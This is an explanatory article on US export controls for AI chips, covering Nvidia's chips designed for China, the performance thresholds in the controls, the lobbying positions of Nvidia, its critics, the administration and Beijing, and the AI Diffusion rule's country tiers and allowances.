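# Nvidia's lobbying against AI chip export controls and hardware governance

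## Export controls on AI chips and governance through hardware

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips on which other companies train and run advanced AI. Since 2022, US export controls have limited which of those chips it may sell to China and some other countries. Export controls forbid sending listed products to certain countries or buyers without government permission. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers, and the government then restricted those too. Since 2025, the company has fought both further limits on its sales and proposals to build tracking or shut-off functions into its chips.

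### Why chips became a point of control

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. A developer trains it by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the numbers slightly each time. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed to draw images in video games. Running a finished model for users takes the same sort of hardware.

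*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the case for governing AI through computing power. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill big data centres and use a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold physical chips from buyers much more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. Computing power is also easy to measure and report. The supply chain depends on a handful of firms at several steps, including chip design, fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia is the most important firm at the design step.

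Compute governance is the oversight of AI by monitoring or limiting access to computing power. It can show a government who is building what, and give it some control over which systems get built, when and by whom. Its main form so far has been export controls, which apply at the moment of sale. A hardware-enabled mechanism, which would keep working after the sale, is any function in a chip, its firmware or its server that helps to enforce or verify a rule about how the chip is used. An example is a check that the chip is still in the country for which the government approved it. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists "chip tracking and throttling mechanisms" among the conditions that the government might attach to future licences, and warns investors that such mandates could introduce vulnerabilities and reduce demand.

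### What an export licence is

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled products, defined by their technical characteristics. A company that wants to ship a listed product to a restricted destination applies to BIS for a licence for that particular sale, and BIS decides together with other agencies. A licence may carry conditions on how the buyer installs, secures and uses the product. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls also cover certain goods, including chips, made abroad with American technology or software.

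The outcome of an export license application depends heavily on the review policy, the standard officials use to judge it. Applicants should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" and a license under a "presumption of approval", while the outcome of "case-by-case" review is open. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore make sales to a market easier or harder to license without changing its list of controlled products. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell one chip, the H200, in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

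BIS can also move quickly. The 2018 act lets it issue a final rule without first publishing a draft or asking for comments, and it can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) recounts that Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD received such notices in late August 2022, several weeks before any general rule existed. Nvidia complains that by the time a new product is ready for market, a new control may already restrict it. The same discretion lets an administration loosen a control without a vote in Congress, which makes the White House an obvious place to lobby.

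### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first general limits, covering advanced chips, computers containing them, and some chipmaking equipment. The equipment limits made it harder for Chinese firms to replace imported chips with their own.

BIS explained its reasons more fully a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It argued that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also argued that the Chinese government was seeking such models to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. BIS said it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with commercial trade.

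The 2022 limits covered only chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for calculation speed and one for the speed of exchanging data with other chips (interconnect bandwidth). The second threshold made some sense because training splits one job among many chips that must keep passing intermediate results to each other. But a chip below either threshold could still be exported. Nvidia's main data-centre chips at the time were the A100 and the newer H100. For China, it made versions called the A800 and H800, which had slower links but ran the calculations that AI mostly uses at the same speed.

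In October 2023, BIS removed interconnect bandwidth from its test for which chips needed an export licence, the National Law Review reported, so a fast enough chip needed one however slow its links. BIS also replaced its earlier measure of computing speed with total processing performance (TPP) and set the main limit at 4,800.

BIS also set a threshold for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, this is meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a single restricted one. For example, three chips with a TPP of 2,000 each would together exceed the single-chip threshold of 4,800. If each has 300 square millimetres of silicon, its performance density is about 6.7, so the rule covers it, because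 it applies to any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

Export Compliance Daily detailed a lower tier that covers two groups of chips with a density under 5.92: those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. BIS said it needed the wider scope to control chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training AI with military applications.

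BIS's 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, with a presumption of approval for many of them. China stayed under a presumption of denial, and sellers now needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it took delivery.

The 43 comments BIS received on the chip provisions of its 2022 rule and on the rule in general included objections that Nvidia would later press. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage and meant to keep the controls as focused as possible. It told commenters who wanted more time to adapt that a six-month delay would have let Chinese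 buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

### How total processing performance works

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on, which is how many binary digits are used to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so a chip can often perform twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying by bit length gives both the same score, so changing the number format alone doesn't move a chip across the export control threshold.

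The H20 is the chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. Its commonly reported speed is about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The H200 is a much faster chip that Nvidia sells generally, and Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, from a company that builds data-centre infrastructure, puts it at 989.5 trillion. The scores are then:

- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- H200: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

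The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit. The H20's is 2,368, about half that limit and 32 points below the 2,400 at which the lower tier starts. A density threshold of 3.2 also applies from a TPP of 1,600, and the H20 could stay below it only with more than 740 square millimetres of silicon (2,368 divided by 3.2). The H20 uses the same very large piece of silicon as the H100, roughly 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9. Nvidia evidently designed the chip to stay within these limits, as the rule permitted.

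### The chips made for China

The table follows the order in Nvidia's annual report. The last row differs from the others because the January 2026 rule loosened a control and the H200 was an existing product.

| US measure | What it turned on | Main Nvidia chips affected | What Nvidia then offered China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of August 2022, rule of October 2022 | Calculating speed together with link speed | A100, H100 | A800, H800 |
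| Rule of October 2023 | TPP and performance density | A800, H800 | H20 |
| Notice of April 2025 | Memory bandwidth and link speed | H20 | H20 under licence, from August 2025 |
| Rule of January 2026 | Case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000 and a cap on memory bandwidth | H200 | H200 under licence |

The April 2025 notice shows that TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip fetches the numbers it calculates with from memory. The H20 reportedly reads about 4 terabytes a second, and Introl gives 4.8 terabytes a second for the H200. The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 at calculation but only about a fifth faster at reading from memory.

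Training is limited mostly by how fast a chip can do arithmetic, but answering a user is limited more by how fast it can read memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read through the numbers that make up the model while doing fairly little arithmetic on each. If a model fills 80 gigabytes and serves a single user, the H20, which reads 4 terabytes a second, needs 20 milliseconds for each pass and can produce at most 50 tokens a second. The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second and can produce at most 60, so its much faster arithmetic makes little difference. Arithmetic speed matters more when operators serve many users in one pass, which uses the spare capacity, but the H20 is still far better at running models than one would expect from its TPP.

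The government responded in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This brought back interconnect bandwidth as a test, which BIS had dropped in 2023. Nvidia now lists TPP, performance density, interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth as the four quantities that the China controls address.

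Computing power is easy to quantify, but no single number captures what a chip is good for. In 2022 and again in 2023, BIS limited some aspects of chip performance, and each time Nvidia built a product that stayed within the limits and was strong in other respects. Whether that counts as compliance or evasion is partly a matter of opinion. Nvidia denies that it follows the letter of the rules but not their spirit. In September 2025, Chinese antitrust regulators made a preliminary finding that offering these degraded products discriminated against Chinese customers and broke the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

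### Nvidia's size and its sales to China

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and its net profit was $65.3 billion. Data centres supplied $107.6 billion of the revenue, or about 93%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The article also reported that these were the first results since the founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is running the company in the interim.

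China's share of Nvidia's business has shrunk while the company has grown. The yearly figures below come from Nvidia's accounts, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 mostly covers calendar year 2025.

| Period | Total revenue | China, including Hong Kong | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
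| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| February to April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $4.55 billion | 6% |

In the same quarter of 2025 the share had been 22%. Nvidia attributes these sales by the headquarters of the direct customer, and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reported that Nvidia adopted this method only during fiscal 2026 and had previously used the shipping destination. A Chinese company's order for delivery in another country now counts as a sale to China, while chips that a Taiwanese manufacturer buys, builds into servers and sells into China count as sales to Taiwan. The table is therefore a fair guide to the trend, but it is a poor measure of how many chips are physically in China.

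It is also a poor guide to sales of AI chips in particular. Between February and April 2026, Nvidia shipped no Hopper-generation data-centre products, which include the H20 and H200, to China, compared with $4.6 billion worth a year earlier. The remaining $4.55 billion of Chinese revenue must therefore have come from other products, and the H200 licences had produced no revenue as of that spring. By the end of fiscal 2026, Nvidia considered itself "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese market for data-centre computing because it had no competitive product that both governments would accept.

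Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which summarises company filings, that figure assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China. Nvidia made the same assumption in its August outlook.

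## The main positions on selling AI chips to China

Nearly all the Americans in this debate say they want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about how chip sales affect that lead. Nvidia and its allies think sales protect it, while supporters of strict limits think sales help China catch up. The Trump administration takes a middle position and permits some sales with conditions. The Chinese government calls the controls illegitimate and also wants its companies to stop relying on American chips.

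Jensen Huang has been Nvidia's main advocate throughout. He resigned as chief executive in November 2026, during a chip-smuggling scandal, and returned later that month, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). On 3 December he defended the company before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

### Nvidia and the "American stack"

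Nvidia's case starts from the idea that AI products rest on a stack of technologies, with chips at the bottom, followed by the software that programs them, then models, then applications. CUDA, the software through which programmers use Nvidia's chips, is the most important layer in the argument. Nvidia has been developing it for about twenty years, and most AI researchers learned their field using it. Programmers must translate CUDA code before it runs on a Huawei chip, and it may still run slowly until they tune it. CUDA also becomes more useful as more people use it, because users find bugs and share the tools they write.

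The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. China will have advanced AI whether or not Nvidia sells it chips, because it has many of the world's AI researchers, plenty of electricity and chipmakers of its own.
2. Developers build for the hardware they can get, and are slow to leave a platform once they have built on it.
3. If Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei gets the Chinese market to itself. It can use the revenue and the experience to improve its chips and then sell them abroad.
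4. Sales in China also help to pay for Nvidia's research in the United States.
5. The United States therefore does better if Nvidia competes in China, and in nearly every other country, than if it stays out.

Huang made most of these points to investors in May 2025. He said China already had AI, and the question was whether one of the world's largest AI markets would run on American platforms. He has also warned about Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. If their developers tune them for Huawei's chips first, users in other countries have a reason to buy those chips too. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that, as of December 2026, he still described licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence and restrictions as a gift to Huawei.

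David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, made much the same case from inside the government. He proposed judging whether the United States had won the AI race by market share, meaning whether most of the world runs on American chips and models or on Huawei's in five years. Sacks argued that selling China a chip much less capable than Nvidia's best would take revenue from Huawei that it would otherwise spend on expanding production.

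Nvidia also has support from think tanks, at least against particular bills. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argued that requiring chipmakers to offer their products to American buyers first would hurt American chipmakers without helping national security. It also argued that several years of experience with such controls suggested the bill would do more harm than good. An article from Brookings, another Washington think tank, also argued that the bill would undermine the American lead in AI.

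The obvious objection is that the chips could help the Chinese military. Huang responded on CNN in July 2025 that China's armed forces wouldn't build on American technology because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. That is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the second premise. Chinese companies face the same risk, and if it is enough to keep the military away from Nvidia's chips, it should at least make companies keep an alternative ready.

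The premise that Nvidia needs Chinese revenue to fund its research looks weak at present. Nvidia already makes very large profits without counting on data-centre sales to China, so a lack of Chinese revenue is unlikely to be holding back its engineers. The premise is stronger for Huawei, which has a much smaller business and would gain more from each extra order.

Nvidia has publicly accepted that Congress may cap its chip sales, a shift from its earlier position. In January 2025, it attacked the AI Diffusion rule, a Biden administration plan to limit chip sales to most of the world, and praised the federal government for having kept out of the design, marketing and sale of mainstream computers. In a press release of 30 November 2026, it expressed confidence in Congress, working with the administration, to limit which chips may go to "countries of concern" and in what quantities. Nvidia issued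 the release three days before Huang had to face the senators, so it may not have made this concession entirely freely.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) argued that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology, that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country, and that open models are important to American innovation. The first principle is the old argument about the stack. The second partly concedes to his critics, but would still allow large sales to China as long as American buyers come first. Huang also admitted that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

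### The case for strict limits

The other side includes people who agree on little else. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, wants to rein in AI development generally. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, sponsored the bill to put American buyers first and presented it as an "America First" measure. 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* described a joint letter in which the two pressed the Commerce Department to act against chips being diverted to China. Their allies include the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, the AI company Anthropic and some security researchers.

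Their shared argument has these steps:

1. Chinese AI developers have good engineers, data and electricity, and what they lack most is computing power.
2. More computing power means better models, more copies of them at work and faster research on the next ones.
3. The Chinese state can put its companies' AI to military use and to surveillance.
4. Chinese chipmakers can't fill the gap for some years.
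5. Each advanced chip that Nvidia sells to China therefore narrows the American lead and strengthens a rival's armed forces, so the United States should not allow the sale.

To support the first premise, supporters of export controls often quote Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. He told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was.

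A sale that is minor for Nvidia can look serious to this side, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose American developers have ten units of computing power and Chinese developers have one. If Nvidia makes one more unit and sells it to China, the world's computing power grows by only 9%, but the American lead falls from 10:1 to 5:1. If an American company had bought that unit instead, the lead would have grown to 11:1.

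Nvidia and its critics also disagree about whether selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers. Brad Carson, the president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in September 2025 that advanced chips were so scarce that each one sold abroad was one the United States couldn't use. Warren similarly argued in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on President Trump's Clearing the Sale* that the approval let Nvidia put China ahead of American startups and universities. Nvidia denied any such trade-off, calling it "categorically false" that sales of the H20 had reduced the supply of its better chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025).

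Nvidia's denial that sales to China reduce supply for American buyers is most plausible for chips already in stock. New chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and ABC News reported in December 2026 that suppliers of both were struggling to keep up with demand. Unless those suppliers have spare capacity, making chips for China uses memory and packaging capacity that could have gone to chips for American buyers.

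Warren relies most on the third premise. In June 2026 she said that these are chips "actually used for military purposes" (Quartz, 2026). At the December hearing she argued that Americans who disagree about regulating AI still agree that the Chinese military shouldn't be able to use American AI technology against them. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, wanted the door to China "slammed shut", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). He complained that Chinese developers were also renting time on American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Renting lets developers train models on chips that never enter China.

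Support for controls also comes from people who have worked for Trump. David Feith, a former senior director for technology on the National Security Council, argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that export controls were important to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages over China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, objected in July 2025 when the administration decided to let H20 sales resume. He argued that the H20 was well ahead of China's own chips at running models, so even a chip built to satisfy the American rules would substantially help Chinese AI.

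The fourth premise is probably the weakest part of this case. If Huawei can catch up quickly, the controls gain little time and Nvidia loses a market. Supporters reply that the American rules also restrict the machines Huawei's suppliers need to make better chips, and that even a few years could matter a great deal.

### Anthropic, Nvidia and the "doomers"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for controls more openly than any other large AI developer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his reasoning in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had just released a strong, cheaply trained model, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed or that chips mattered less than people had thought.

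Amodei disagreed. He wrote that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls every year, and that DeepSeek's result was roughly in line with that trend. When costs fall, companies spend as much as before, or more, to train a better model, because better models are worth so much. On this view, efficient methods make each chip more valuable to whoever holds it. Amodei expected that by 2026 or 2027 the most capable systems would need millions of chips. If China could get that many, it and the United States would both have such systems; otherwise, the United States and its allies might be alone in having them, at least for a while.

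A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei responded to the argument about the American stack by comparing the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company had made the missile casings. China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and he thinks the most important period in AI's development will probably fall within those years. The benefits Nvidia describes come from habits that developers form over a long time, so someone who shares Amodei's timetable could accept everything Nvidia claims about CUDA and still oppose the sales.

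Anthropic has interests here too. It competes with Chinese developers, who would be weaker without Nvidia's chips, and it needs many chips itself. But Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which gave Anthropic a reason to keep quiet. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that Amodei still opposed selling China either powerful chips or the equipment for making them.

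Nvidia and Anthropic had their sharpest public exchange in the spring of 2025. On 30 April, Anthropic published its position on the AI Diffusion rule, which was due to take effect in May. It wanted the government to keep the rule, lower the amount of computing power that buyers in many countries could purchase without a licence, and spend more on enforcement. As evidence of smuggling, it cited processors hidden in fake baby bumps and graphics chips packed with live lobsters.

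Nvidia ridiculed the examples the next day, saying that American firms should concentrate on innovation rather than tell "tall tales" about large, heavy and delicate electronics being transported that way. It added that China had capable experts at every layer of the AI stack and that the United States couldn't win in AI by manipulating regulators.

The stories did have a basis, since customs officers had reported seizing computer processors strapped under a woman's clothes and graphics cards shipped with lobsters. But Nvidia was right that nobody smuggles a rack of AI servers under their clothes. Anthropic had picked vivid examples that showed little about how data-centre chips move, and Nvidia answered them without addressing the claim they were meant to support. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that nineteen months later, Huang told the senators he did, "regretfully",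 believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

By September 2025, Nvidia was using a broader label for its critics, "doomer", which is slang for somebody who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. When the Senate included Banks's proposal in a draft of the annual defence bill, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the AI Diffusion rule had been a self-defeating policy "based on doomer science fiction". It also accused unnamed pundits of feeding Congress "fake news" about chip supply. "Doomer" is usually aimed at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Some of its members decided that the best way to do this was to prevent an AI catastrophe.

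The "doomer" label is partly accurate, since a few of Anthropic's early investors were prominent in or near that movement and Amodei does worry about catastrophe. But it fits Banks and Scott badly, because their argument is about a foreign army and would hold even if AI posed no danger to humanity as a whole. Carson even defended the bill as a way to speed up American AI research, which is the opposite of what a doomer is supposed to want. The label is mostly wrong as a description of the coalition, but it made more sense as lobbying because it encouraged Republicans to see a Republican's amendment as a left-wing cause.

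### The Trump administration's middle course

The administration accepts much of Nvidia's argument and part of the opposing one. It holds that selling China chips some way behind the best won't let it overtake the United States, and that these sales keep Chinese developers on American technology and take business from Huawei. It also holds that the government can attach conditions to each sale and collect money from it. So it allows the sale of older chips under licence, but not the newest ones.

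Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described this position frankly in July 2025, when the administration decided to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China. He told CNBC that China wouldn't get America's best chip, or its second or third best. He said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to the American technology stack.

In December 2025, President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, but not the newer Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. The United States would receive 25% of the proceeds, which ABC News says he called a tariff. He complained that the Biden administration had made American companies spend billions of dollars on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. BIS implemented the announcement the following month through its policy of case-by-case review.

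The meaning of "older" has stretched quickly. Trump's announcement on the H200 came only five months after Lutnick's remarks on the H20, and the H200 is far faster at calculation. If chips qualify by how far they trail Nvidia's best product, each new generation makes the previous one eligible, and the chips China may buy keep improving. Supporters of the policy can reply that the size of the gap is what matters, since American buyers get better chips too. Critics answer that a chip doesn't become less useful to an army because a better one exists elsewhere.

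The payment is hard to justify with either argument the policy draws on. Taking 25% of the price doesn't make a chip safe if it is dangerous in Chinese hands, and taxing the sale is odd if it serves American interests. The simplest defence is that the public should get something when the government grants a company a valuable permission.

The administration also distinguishes between China and other countries. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it called for exporting the full American AI stack to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, arguing that they would otherwise turn to rivals. In the same plan, it recommended tighter enforcement of the controls and told officials to look into location verification, which means checking that chips are where they are supposed to be.

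In November 2026, the emphasis moved towards enforcement when BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power in other countries. BIS said the United States was committed to spreading American technology for legitimate commercial purposes while protecting sensitive technology. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual disclosure for an agency to make about its own regulation.

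Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, set out two of the main changes:

- Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips that a data centre will use to provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China.
- Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

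The policy can look contradictory. A Chinese company may buy H200s with a licence, while a Malaysian data centre now needs a licence to buy the chips it would use to serve that company. The administration can defend this as consistent, since it wants to review the sale first in both cases. Nvidia supports legislation to give the new remote-access rules a firmer legal basis.

### Beijing's two arguments

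The Chinese government objected to the November rule within a day of its release. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that one country applies its laws to what people do in others. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and holding down China's high-tech industries without justification. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry also said the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

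Beijing argues that trade between Chinese companies and willing foreign sellers is lawful and ordinary, and that a government may restrict it only for real security reasons. It says the American reasons are a pretext for keeping a competitor down, and that the controls also apply in third countries that never agreed to them. It concludes that the controls are illegitimate and that Washington should lift them and settle its concerns by negotiation.

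Beijing's complaint about third countries is accurate, since the November rule does govern what a data centre in Singapore may do with chips it has bought. Its objection in principle is less convincing, because China has announced similar rules. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and some of the controls covered goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. China suspended them a month later as part of a truce with Washington.

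Beijing's second argument is that China should make its own chips, accepting worse ones for a time if necessary, because a country that depends on another for an essential technology can be cut off whenever the other chooses. On this view, the United States has already proven the danger by cutting off one chip after another, and the argument would hold even if it lifted every control. Xi Jinping made the general point in 2016, years before the chip controls, when he called dependence on others for core technology China's greatest hidden danger. In April 2025 he told the Communist Party's leadership to pursue self-reliance in AI, including in advanced chips.

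China's government can consistently demand American chips and discourage its companies from buying them if the chips are a stopgap. China loses nothing by having the option to buy, and it can use the chips while its own industry catches up. It wants to avoid the dependence that Lutnick hoped to create. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that his remark about addiction had helped turn Chinese officials against the H20. China's internet regulator also questioned Nvidia that summer about whether the chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for outsiders. Nvidia denied that it did.

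### Where the positions part on the facts

Some of this disagreement is about values and priorities, such as how much commercial loss a given reduction in military risk is worth. But much of it is about three questions that evidence could in principle settle.

**Do sales create dependence?** Nvidia and the administration's case for sales depends on Chinese developers coming to rely on American chips and continuing to do so. If they use American chips only until Huawei's are good enough, a sale gives China computing power now and leaves the United States with little influence later. Beijing's policy aims for that outcome. Opponents of sales, for their part, need to show that blocking Nvidia won't make Huawei improve much faster than it otherwise would. If it does, the controls could create the competitor that Huang warns about.

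**How much diversion is there?** Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to buyers or countries that have no licence for them. Huang accepts that some smuggling happens, but he has "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers aren't sending chips to China (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*). In June 2026 he told shareholders that data centres built from smuggled chips were unworkable (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, enough for several very large data centres. Supporters of controls would take a high figure as a reason to enforce them properly, while opponents could take it as a sign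 that the controls cost American companies sales without keeping chips out of China.

Nvidia offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia will now require it for non-American "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI computing power. The company has long resisted a government mandate to build such functions into the chips because it thinks they could give attackers a way in. If tracking works and is secure, the United States could sell more freely to countries like Malaysia with less fear of where the chips go next. Tracking would do much less to settle the argument over licensed sales to China, because a chip in its approved location could still do work that Senators Warren and Banks want to prevent.

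## The AI Diffusion rule and its withdrawal

The 2022 and 2023 controls targeted China and countries from which chips might easily reach it. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that covered the whole world, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. "Diffusion" here means the spread of AI from country to country. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and BIS repealed most of it in November 2026.

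BIS gave its reasons in the rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Its security concerns were similar to those of 2023, and included the risk that advanced models would support cyberattacks or help non-experts make chemical and biological weapons. It also thought the same models could do a lot of good if vetted organisations used them under secure conditions. So it wanted American chips to spread, while keeping the largest clusters and the best models in places it trusted.

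### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send the fastest AI chips anywhere in the world. How easily a buyer could get one, or avoid needing one, depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer had its headquarters. The regulatory text, available in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from a database of AI laws and policies, sorts countries into three groups:

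- **The United States and 18 partners.** These were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based in this group could receive chips there without a licence once they had certified how they would use them.
- **Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo.** The law firm Perkins Coie lists 22 of the latter, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Applications faced a presumption of denial.
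- **Everyone else.** BIS would presume approval until a country reached a fixed total of computing power, and then refuse.

The middle group included India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, but also close US partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025). Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, so the rule divided the EU's single market.

### What a middle-group country could import

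Each middle-group country had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The H100 contains the same processor as the H200 and so has the same score of 15,832, which means the allowance covered about 49,900 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,832). Perkins Coie put it at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The US government could raise a country's allowance by up to 100% if that country's government gave it certain assurances. Chips delivered before 2025 didn't count against the allowance.

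The allowance applied only to ordinary licences, and there were several other ways to buy.

| Way of buying | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–27 | 49,900 |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | 99,800 |
| Operator approved for one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
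| Operator approved for most of the world | 7% of the company's own AI computing power in any one middle-group country | Depends on the company |

In Poland, for example, a university that wanted 1,000 H100s could have bought them as a small order, which wouldn't have counted towards the national total because BIS added up only licensed chips. A cloud company that wanted 30,000 would have needed a licence and used 475 million TPP, or 60% of the allowance. If a second company then asked for 25,000, there would have been room for only about 19,900. Poland could have made room by giving the assurances, or the first company could have become an approved operator, with its own allowance.

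Because the limit was set in TPP, it would have allowed fewer chips if they were more powerful. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is commonly reported to perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. The same allowance would have covered only about 22,000 B200s.

Every middle-group country got the same basic allowance. The law firm ArentFox Schiff complained in *The Parting Blow* that this put India on the same footing as the Solomon Islands. India could have licensed about one H100 for every 28,000 people, and the Solomon Islands about one for every 16. A uniform cap makes some sense if the aim is to limit the largest possible cluster in any one country, but it is a strange way to distribute a technology that BIS said it wanted to spread.

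### Approved data-centre operators

For large projects, the scheme for approved operators mattered more than the country allowances. A company based in the top group could apply for approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Once approved, it could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed up to 70,000 in Malaysia, for example, and up to 250,000 across all the middle-group countries.

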